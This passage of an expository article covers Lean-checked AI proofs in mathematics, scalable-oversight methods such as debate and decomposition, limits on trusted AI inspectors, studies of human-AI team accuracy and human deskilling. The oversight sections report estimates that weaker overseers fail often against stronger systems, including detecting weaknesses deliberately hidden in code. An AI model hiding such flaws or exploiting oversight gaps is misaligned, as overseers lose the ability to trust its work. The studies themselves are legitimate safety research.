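Here c is a positive constant. A polynomial number of operations, n^k, can be written as exp(k × log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. OpenAI's proof has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3, which gives a weaker bound but leads to the same conclusion.

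In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A formal statement of the theorem would therefore be false if it claimed that the permanent is hard in every number system. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) notes that mathematicians need a different polynomial for this case.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and names Claude as its only author. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines. No mathematician had worked through Anthropic's proof by hand when the company released it. Aaronson considers the Lean versions far stronger evidence than journals normally require, and he is impatient with critics who treat unused code or small differences in wording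 as a refutation.

### The disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture

The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture states that every smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map and its inverse are both smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth and has a continuous inverse, the cube root. The cube root is not smooth because it has no finite slope at zero.

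An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, 2026. The papers total about 465 pages, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026). They use two methods, one from knot theory (Khovanov homology) and one that counts solutions to equations from physics (monopoles). The Lean proof uses the monopole method to show that one particular space has the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but is not smoothly equivalent to it, which is enough to disprove a conjecture about all such spaces. The proof passed a public build with only Lean's standard axioms and no steps left unproved.

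The Lean theorem doesn't cover the knot-theory method or the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many of these spaces. Kim Morrison, who helped invent the tools behind the knot-theory method, was delighted that it had worked but joked that without a Lean proof it might be nonsense. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison invites readers to use their own AI systems to work on the missing formal proof and asks mathematicians to correct the plan for it.

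Outsiders can divide the remaining work. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) separates reading the formal statement for hidden assumptions, which takes someone who knows the mathematics, from rerunning the proof, which mainly takes a powerful computer.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

A proof can be certain but teach people very little. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. In messages her husband quotes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the central construction "alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for two key properties of one component,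 it pieced them together from claims scattered through the paper.

Understanding a proof matters because mathematicians want to reuse its method. Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, quoted by 张, calls the VP ≠ VNP results a powerful tool but says researchers still need to find out where it applies. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show them that. An AI system can explain the proof, but Lean's kernel doesn't check explanations written in ordinary prose. A reader could therefore trust the theorem completely and still be misled about why it is true.

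Human reviewers can also miss errors. The computer scientist László Babai's method for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, according to Novaknown. A machine check is now usually better evidence of a proof's validity than a careful reading is. People still have to read the statement being proved, and the proof too if they want to learn from it.

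### Why long reports are hard to check

Most work that people give AI systems has no equivalent of Lean. A research report on a proposed drug policy might contain 200 factual claims, as well as judgments about which evidence to include and how much weight to give it. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13%.

Checking a sample of claims can easily miss a small number of errors. If five of the 200 claims are wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has a 59% chance of finding none of them. A reader who checks 60 still has a 16% chance of missing all five. This may be acceptable if the errors are minor, but one of them could be the figure the recommendation depends on. Sampling also cannot reveal an important study that the report left out.

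Checking also takes time, and the gain from AI disappears if checking takes as long as doing the work. In METR's study of AI-written software changes, automatic tests missed many faults, so experts had to read the code.

### Splitting a question into parts

One proposal is to divide a question until each part is small enough for a person to check. A hospital deciding whether to switch to a new drug could ask separately whether the trial measured the right outcome, whether its patients resembled the hospital's own, and what the switch would cost. It could then divide the first question into how the researchers assigned patients to groups and how many dropped out.

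The number of parts grows quickly. If each question splits into ten and the process goes three levels deep, there are 1,000 small questions, which would take a person about 83 hours at five minutes each. Someone also has to check that the division left nothing out and that the answers to the parts settle the original question. Some judgments cannot be divided at all, such as whether several weak pieces of evidence together make a convincing case.

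### Having two AI systems argue

Debate lets a judge avoid checking every part. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and each tries to expose the weakest point in the other's case. In the example with 1,000 small questions, an AI that disputes the conclusion has to say which of the ten main parts is wrong, then which part of that one, then which small question. If it can find the mistake, the judge only has to check one path of three steps instead of the whole tree.

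In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. They showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could in theory settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone. In their small experiment, a program had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

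In a 2024 experiment, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they had not read, while AI debaters who had the text argued for different answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They had solid evidence to rely on, because the debaters could quote the story and a program marked the genuine quotations. The judges lacked information more than reasoning ability. A judge who has all the information but can't follow the argument has a harder task.

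In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have strong opinions. Judges assessed factual claims after either a debate between two AI systems or a conversation with a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall, by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among skeptics. Even after a debate, human judges were right only 70.1% of the time.

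Debate may become less effective as the gap in ability between an AI system and its overseer grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, used games between language models to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger. The estimate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding a weakness deliberately hidden in code. Debate did much better than the other games, but it still failed almost half the time, which is too often for an important decision.

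A long argument can also contain a mistake that neither side can locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. An honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the mistake. The judge can't side with whoever complains, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound argument. Debate therefore works best when mistakes are easy to show once someone has found them.

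### Asking for evidence that people can test

People can also ask a system for something they can test without following its reasoning. For a data analysis, this might be the program and the original data, so that someone else can rerun it. For a scientific theory, it might be a prediction that would probably fail if the theory were wrong.

Suppose a scientist gives an AI-generated theory a 50% chance of being right. It predicts a result that should occur 90% of the time if the theory is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. If the result occurs, the scientist should raise the probability to 75%, and a second, independent result of the same kind would raise it to 90%. A result that everyone already expected without the theory would hardly change the probability.

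Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want qualified experts to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify systems that perform well. They prefer this to explanations that a second, simpler model produces after the fact. Such an explanation must leave out some of what the original model computed, since otherwise it would be as hard to understand as the original.

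The proposal makes sense for a medical scanner that reads thousands of similar images, because experts can compare its answers with later diagnoses. It is less useful for a one-time decision with no comparable cases. A good record on predictions that people can test quickly is also weaker evidence about predictions that take 20 years to test, because the system may be much better at the first kind.

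### A limit on accurate and trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
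- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The proof uses the task of deciding whether a computer program always finishes or can run forever. For an AI system A, it constructs a program G that queries A about whether G itself always finishes. G enters an endless loop if A answers that it does, and stops immediately if A gives any other answer.

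1. Suppose A answers that G always finishes. G then runs forever, so the answer is false.
2. An accurate system gives no false answers, so A cannot answer this way.
3. G therefore receives some other answer and stops immediately.
4. G always finishes, and anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it by these steps.

A can't correctly answer that G runs forever either, so it has to output "don't know". People who trust A can therefore solve a problem that A cannot. This simple version assumes that A always gives an answer and never acts at random. The full proof removes those assumptions by having G examine a written record of A's calculation instead of running A.

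Training a new system to recognize G doesn't help, because someone can write another program that refers to the new system. Time limits don't avoid the problem either. For a limit of a billion steps, there is a program that A would need almost a billion steps to judge, although a person can settle the question with a short proof. A similar result holds for systems that give probabilities, even if the probabilities are allowed to be off by up to 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but the system never gives an answer for it.

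The theorem doesn't show that people reason better than AI. Consider the question "Will Ann answer no to this question?" Whichever answer Ann gives makes the other one correct. A friend who knows that Ann will stay silent can answer correctly, but this doesn't make the friend more intelligent. The person in the proof has a similar advantage, and also relies on A being accurate. If A isn't accurate, G might run forever and the person's proof would fail.

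Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. It could be superhuman at medicine or engineering and fail only on unusual programs that refer to the system itself. The main theorem does not cover a system that makes one mistake in a million answers, though it might be good enough for most purposes.

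The theorem rules out an automatic inspector that people can rely on completely and that never misses anything a person could prove. A buyer should expect a reliable inspector of software to answer "don't know" sometimes, and should be suspicious of one that never does. If people ask the system that finds an answer to prove it too, they need to trust only the proof checker, which is much smaller and which they can test separately. People who accept an answer only when Lean accepts its proof still can't settle every question, but they don't have to assume that the AI that wrote the proof is honest or capable.

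## What people add when the AI is stronger

A person who can check an AI system's answers can correct them. But if the system is usually right, some corrections will replace a right answer with a wrong one. The person improves the result only if the good corrections outnumber the bad ones.

Researchers judge teams of people and AI by two standards. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Complementarity, which many papers call synergy, means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, writes both as differences:

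augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

complementarity = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers 69%. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was therefore 14 percentage points, but complementarity, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 4. If accuracy were the only goal, a website would have done better to use the AI alone.

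### When an override helps

Suppose an AI system is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a person takes over ten of them. The AI would have been right on seven of the ten, and the person is right on five. The team scores 90 − 7 + 5 = 88, two fewer than the AI alone. If the person had been right on eight, the team would have scored 91. In general:

team accuracy = a + s × (h − m)

Here a is the AI's accuracy on all cases and s is the share of cases the person takes over. On those cases, the person's accuracy is h and the AI's would have been m. The team beats the AI only if h is greater than m. A person who is much worse than the AI overall can still help by choosing to take over cases where they are more accurate than the AI.

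In the example, seven and five add up to more than ten because the person and the AI can both be right on the same case. They cannot both be right when the person sees the AI's answer and replaces it with a different one. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of the two conflicting answers is right, so overrides improve accuracy only if the person is right on more than half of them.

As the AI gets better, people have less room to improve on its answers. The table shows what happens if a person corrects half of the AI's mistakes but also makes 2% of its right answers wrong.

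| AI alone, out of 100 | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 1.6 | 88.4 |
| 90 | 5 | 1.8 | 93.2 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 95.6 |
| 99 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

The person's habits are the same in every row, but they add more than eight points to the weakest system and subtract 1.5 from the strongest. The person starts to make results worse once the AI is right about 96% of the time. To improve on the strongest system, the person would have to spoil fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* calls human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel", since it has few chances left to improve a decision and many to make it worse.

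A person can add even less to a stronger AI when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the AI gets ten wrong and the person, working alone, would get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person would be right on about eight of the AI's ten mistakes. If the person's 20 mistakes include all ten of the AI's, the person cannot correct any of them. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) accounts for this correlation between errors in its mathematical limits on how much a team can gain.

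People may also fail to notice that their evidence overlaps with the AI's. If a doctor and an AI system both react to the same shadow on a scan, they are relying on the same evidence, but the doctor may treat the AI's agreement as a second opinion. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this mistake. In the model, the team, the person alone or the AI alone can be the most accurate, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. A more capable AI can make the team less accurate. When the model was applied to real systems, GPT-4o fell in the region where the AI alone is best, while the weaker Llama-3.1-8B was on the border of the region where the team is best.

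### What experiments have found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so a g of −0.5 means half a standard deviation worse. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The team did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

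In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A second part of the hotel-review experiment fits this explanation. When identifying birds in photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%.

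Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a meta-analysis on generative AI. AI agents carry it out and keep it up to date. It combines 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

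Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most research on working with AI cannot show whether the person was needed. The meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably missing. The agents' work was checked by hand on just 30 papers at each stage. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differ in many other ways, so the division of labor may not be the cause.

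*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of the override rule for yes-or-no decisions. If the AI is more accurate overall and the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, the team is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person is right on more than half of their overrides. The paper also examines seven sets of clinical data in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

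| Diagnosis | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Heart rhythm | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Knee injury | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesion | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fracture | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

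In the first four rows, the AI was stronger than the doctors, the doctors were right on fewer than half of their overrides, and the team did worse than the AI. In the other three, the team did better than either the AI or the doctors alone. The rule holds only approximately here because doctors sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI. The AI was also simulated in five of the seven cases.

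Campagner and colleagues call the result in the first four rows a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts from the bleeding study suggest a different problem, that doctors deferred to the AI too rarely. When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor kept the wrong answer 63% of the time.

The doctors had something to contribute, because their first answer was right on 485 of the 852 cases that the AI got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or the AI would have been right 93% of the time. In mathematics, a proof checker can often settle such a disagreement, but the doctors had no equivalent.

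*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge a case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was right, the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people given the AI's answer as advice took it only 34% of the time. The procedure was more accurate than advice overall because the AI was usually right, but when the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 percentage points worse.

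### Choosing among AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found much better teamwork in quiz competitions, where 23 experienced trivia players competed alongside 16 AI agents. On one type of question, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. They would have scored 77.6% by always picking the better of their two AI teammates, so they were adding some knowledge of their own.

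Much of the gain still came from choosing well between two AI systems. When the systems disagreed, the players picked the right one 27.1% of the time in early rounds and 75.0% later. Decisions based on the systems' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Players also made predictable mistakes. When one AI teammate gave the same wrong answer they had, they failed to switch to a correct alternative 64.5% of the time.

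Another part of the competition tested delegation. The AI agents could press the buzzer and answer without approval, and a wrong answer ended the whole team's chance. Players could mute an agent they didn't trust. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on, although most muted them too late.

The study's conditions favored teamwork. The question writers looked for questions on which people and AI would make up for each other's weaknesses, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. A better model might choose between two AI answers as well as the players did. The study shows that people can learn when to trust particular systems, but it is weak evidence that a strong new system would do better with their help.

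Back-and-forth work may be more useful than one-way advice. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people gained 16 to 24 percentage points on average from working with AI, and they gained even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, teams gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. The 16 to 24 point gain is relative to people working alone, so it measures augmentation rather than synergy.

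### When only the person has a key fact

People should have the best chance of improving on a stronger AI when they have information it lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 752 participants.

Participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined whether hiring was the right decision. The AI had no access to the personality rating. Participants didn't see it either for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20 they did, and the researchers told them that the AI lacked it. Participants decided once before seeing the AI's recommendation and once after, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation,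 and two others also saw the AI's reasoning, one in a short version and the other in a long version.

| | No reasoning | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the private rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the private rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the private rating, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew it was missing the most important fact. They also gained less from the private rating. The long version contained three lines of reasoning and the short version only the first, but the two had similar effects.

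"Crowds out" is a strong term for this, because participants who saw the long version still got more than four fifths of the gain that the rating brought to those who saw no reasoning. Part of the difference may also arise because seeing the reasoning had already made participants slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information. The experiment does show that people can come to trust an AI system more for a reason unrelated to whether it is right, which helps them when the AI knows more than they do and hurts them when it knows less. This added trust may also be why Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that explanations are associated with larger gains over people working alone.

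### Chess teams after the engines won

Chess has the longest record of people working with a superhuman machine. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player may consult a chess program, or engine. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and engines, and players called the mixed teams centaurs. Shoresh (2024) reports in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs outperformed both the best people and the best engines in tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The engines were already superhuman, so people added something despite being weaker overall.

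What human players added changed as chess engines improved. Early centaur players supplied strategy while the engine calculated. Later, according to research cited in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, ordinary chess skill predicted the winner less well, and skill at choosing and tuning engines mattered more. In 2017, an engine playing alone won a major freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third. A single tournament is weak evidence, but centaurs no longer had a clear lead.

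In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game, engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

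Engines based on neural networks then made such discoveries rare. Edwards took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game of that final, he had a plan to force an enemy pawn forward step by step. He believed the plan would work, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed a draw under the rules.

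According to CCLA, a correspondence chess organization, draws rose from 75.0% of games in the 25th world championship final to 93.4% in the 30th. In the 32nd they fell to 87.5%, but one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games. Both sides had an engine and a person, so these figures do not directly compare such teams with engines alone. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most players believe, a person could also improve many moves without changing a result. Still, the figures show that a person with an engine now seldom contributes enough to beat another person with an engine.

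Human ideas might still improve on those of a stronger AI, but a machine may be better than people at judging when to use them. Shoresh built a simulated team from Leela, a superhuman chess engine, and Maia, a network trained to imitate human moves. The two had a high potential to complement each other if something could recognize which had the better move in each position. A network trained to do this did it better than a chess expert.

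### What people learned from superhuman players

People can also gain from a stronger system by learning from it and then playing without it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, for ideas that do not appear in human games. They represented each idea as a direction in the network's internal activity, then kept the ideas that contained information missing from human games and helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves.

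Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn will advance to drive it away. The pawn's advance leaves a weakness near the enemy king that later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. The grandmaster solving it had moved the bishop straight to its final square, which left the pawn where it was.

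| Grandmaster | Right before study | Right after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, although one solved only one more puzzle than before. The puzzles varied in difficulty and no comparison group practiced without AlphaZero's solutions, so chance or ordinary practice could explain part of the gain. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for one idea before studying that idea, then missed the move in a new puzzle on the same idea afterward. The experiment is encouraging evidence that some of the best players in the world can learn from a superhuman system, but it is too small to show how much.

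Go provides much more evidence. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman program to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. Their decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived, possibly in part because they tried more new moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that observing the AI's reasoning process seems to have helped players improve.

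This contrasts with the hiring experiment, where seeing the AI's reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. Those participants read the reasoning once and received no feedback between decisions, while a Go professional can study a program's play for months and test what they learn in games. However, because a program rates the moves, a player who has memorized the moves it rates highest will score well, whether or not they understand them. Also, the fact that people play better than they used to does not mean that a person could now improve the program's decisions.

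### What may remain for people

Private knowledge is the most straightforward reason to keep a person involved. A manager who has met a candidate, or a nurse who saw a patient yesterday, may know something that is in no record. But they can tell the AI what they know. In the hiring experiment, the AI was missing only one number, a rating, and Chen and colleagues had set up the task so that the AI was more accurate than people when both had the same information. A manager who typed in the rating would probably have lost the advantage. People would still have knowledge that they cannot easily put into words or do not realize is relevant, but they are also most likely to forget to use this knowledge.

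People may also have to decide what the AI should try to achieve. A system may predict exactly how two cancer treatments will affect a patient, but the patient still has to weigh a longer life against worse side effects. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* lists setting objectives among the ways people can remain useful once they can no longer improve individual decisions. Mollick did something similar when he complained that the literature course his AI system had made was joyless, and the system fixed it within minutes.

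However, people often do not know what they want until they see the options, and the AI may write those options. A system that has learned from millions of complaints might predict a patient's choice more accurately than a doctor could in a hurried conversation. If so, the reason to ask the patient is mainly that the decision belongs to them, rather than that asking is more accurate.

Responsibility is a similar reason to keep people involved. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation may be impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and that augmentation is a useful standard in those cases. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want someone who can explain the decision, pay compensation or lose a license.

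But requiring a person's approval can reduce accuracy. In the bleeding study, doctors who had the final say made between five and six more wrong diagnoses per hundred than the AI alone. They could have matched the AI by approving everything it proposed, but then they would have been answerable for decisions they had not really made, and might have lost the skill to make them. A hospital could instead take responsibility for the whole system, as a manufacturer does for a machine, and have doctors review a sample of cases and all complaints. The hospital would then be answerable for mistakes, but no doctor would have personally considered most patients' cases.

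## Skills, persuasion and the handing over of decisions

An experiment can show whether a person improves on an AI system's decisions today. But after months or years of relying on the system, that person may have less skill, less interest in the work and different beliefs, and their employer may have stopped expecting people to make the decisions.

### How less practice weakens the ability to notice errors

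A reviewer usually needs some idea of what the right answer would look like to notice that an answer is wrong. Experts get that idea by making judgments and later finding out whether they were right. If an AI system supplies the answer first, the reviewer makes fewer judgments of their own and learns less from each case.

Better systems make this problem worse. A doctor who reviews 1,000 cases a year has 100 errors to find if the system is wrong 10% of the time, but only ten if it is wrong 1% of the time. Staying attentive is also hard when almost every answer is right. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automation left operators with the hardest situations and took away the routine work that had kept them in practice.

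An employer may not notice that a reviewer is losing skill. Suppose a system is right on 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer corrects half of its five mistakes without changing any right answers. The final accuracy is 97.5%. If the reviewer's skill declines until they correct only one mistake in ten, accuracy is still 95.5%. The reviewer has lost four fifths of their ability to catch errors, but accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points. The full loss becomes apparent when the system breaks down or is given a kind of case that it handles badly.

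### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known measurements of this effect come from colonoscopy. A doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. After the introduction, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations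 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. But at the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its screening program. This freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. She also thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after the statistical adjustments.

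The examinations with AI also give reason to doubt that lost skill was the only change. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower share than they had found without help a few months earlier. If only skill had changed, AI should have made up for at least part of the loss, because this system had raised detection by about a fifth in trials. The low figure suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that busier doctors hurried. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

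A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
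|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more while they had AI. Their later rate was 36.3%, but adjusting for differences between patients removes almost all of the apparent lasting gain. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely in Norway, although a smaller one is possible.

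Both results could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of knowledge. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

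For *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. He concludes that the size and duration of such effects are still unknown. His review also covers a trial in which wrong AI advice misled doctors even though they had training in how AI works.

### Students who have not yet learned the skill

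Students who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors risk losing. The little evidence about training in colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later examinations. With so few doctors, though, one gifted trainee could produce that result.

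Schools provide more evidence, but most of it cannot separate the effect of AI from other differences between students. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a research review by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, counted 52 papers in November that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools. Schwartz (2026), in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, reports that the 52 were drawn from a collection of 1,686 papers. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

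In the March edition of the review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved students' mathematics practice, programming and writing while they could use it. When students later worked without it, the results were mixed. Many of the experiments were short, some only 20 minutes, and many participants were over 18.

A field experiment in Turkey shows how these two results can occur together. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, divided nearly a thousand high-school students into three groups for mathematics practice. One group used an ordinary chatbot, one used a tutor chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, and one had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had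 never had AI. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group, so the practice scores overstated what students had learned with both tools.

Summaries of this research can also mislead. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 studies that pool the evidence on AI in education. All 39 reported benefits, but the audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. A school that wants to know what its students have learned should therefore test them without AI as well as with it.

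### Young mathematicians and the wish to continue

People may also give up a skill because they no longer see a future in it. Mathematics is the first research field in which AI has overtaken specialists on some of their most famous problems. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

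Romero (2026) reports the main results in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. The career question was whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed over the previous couple of months.

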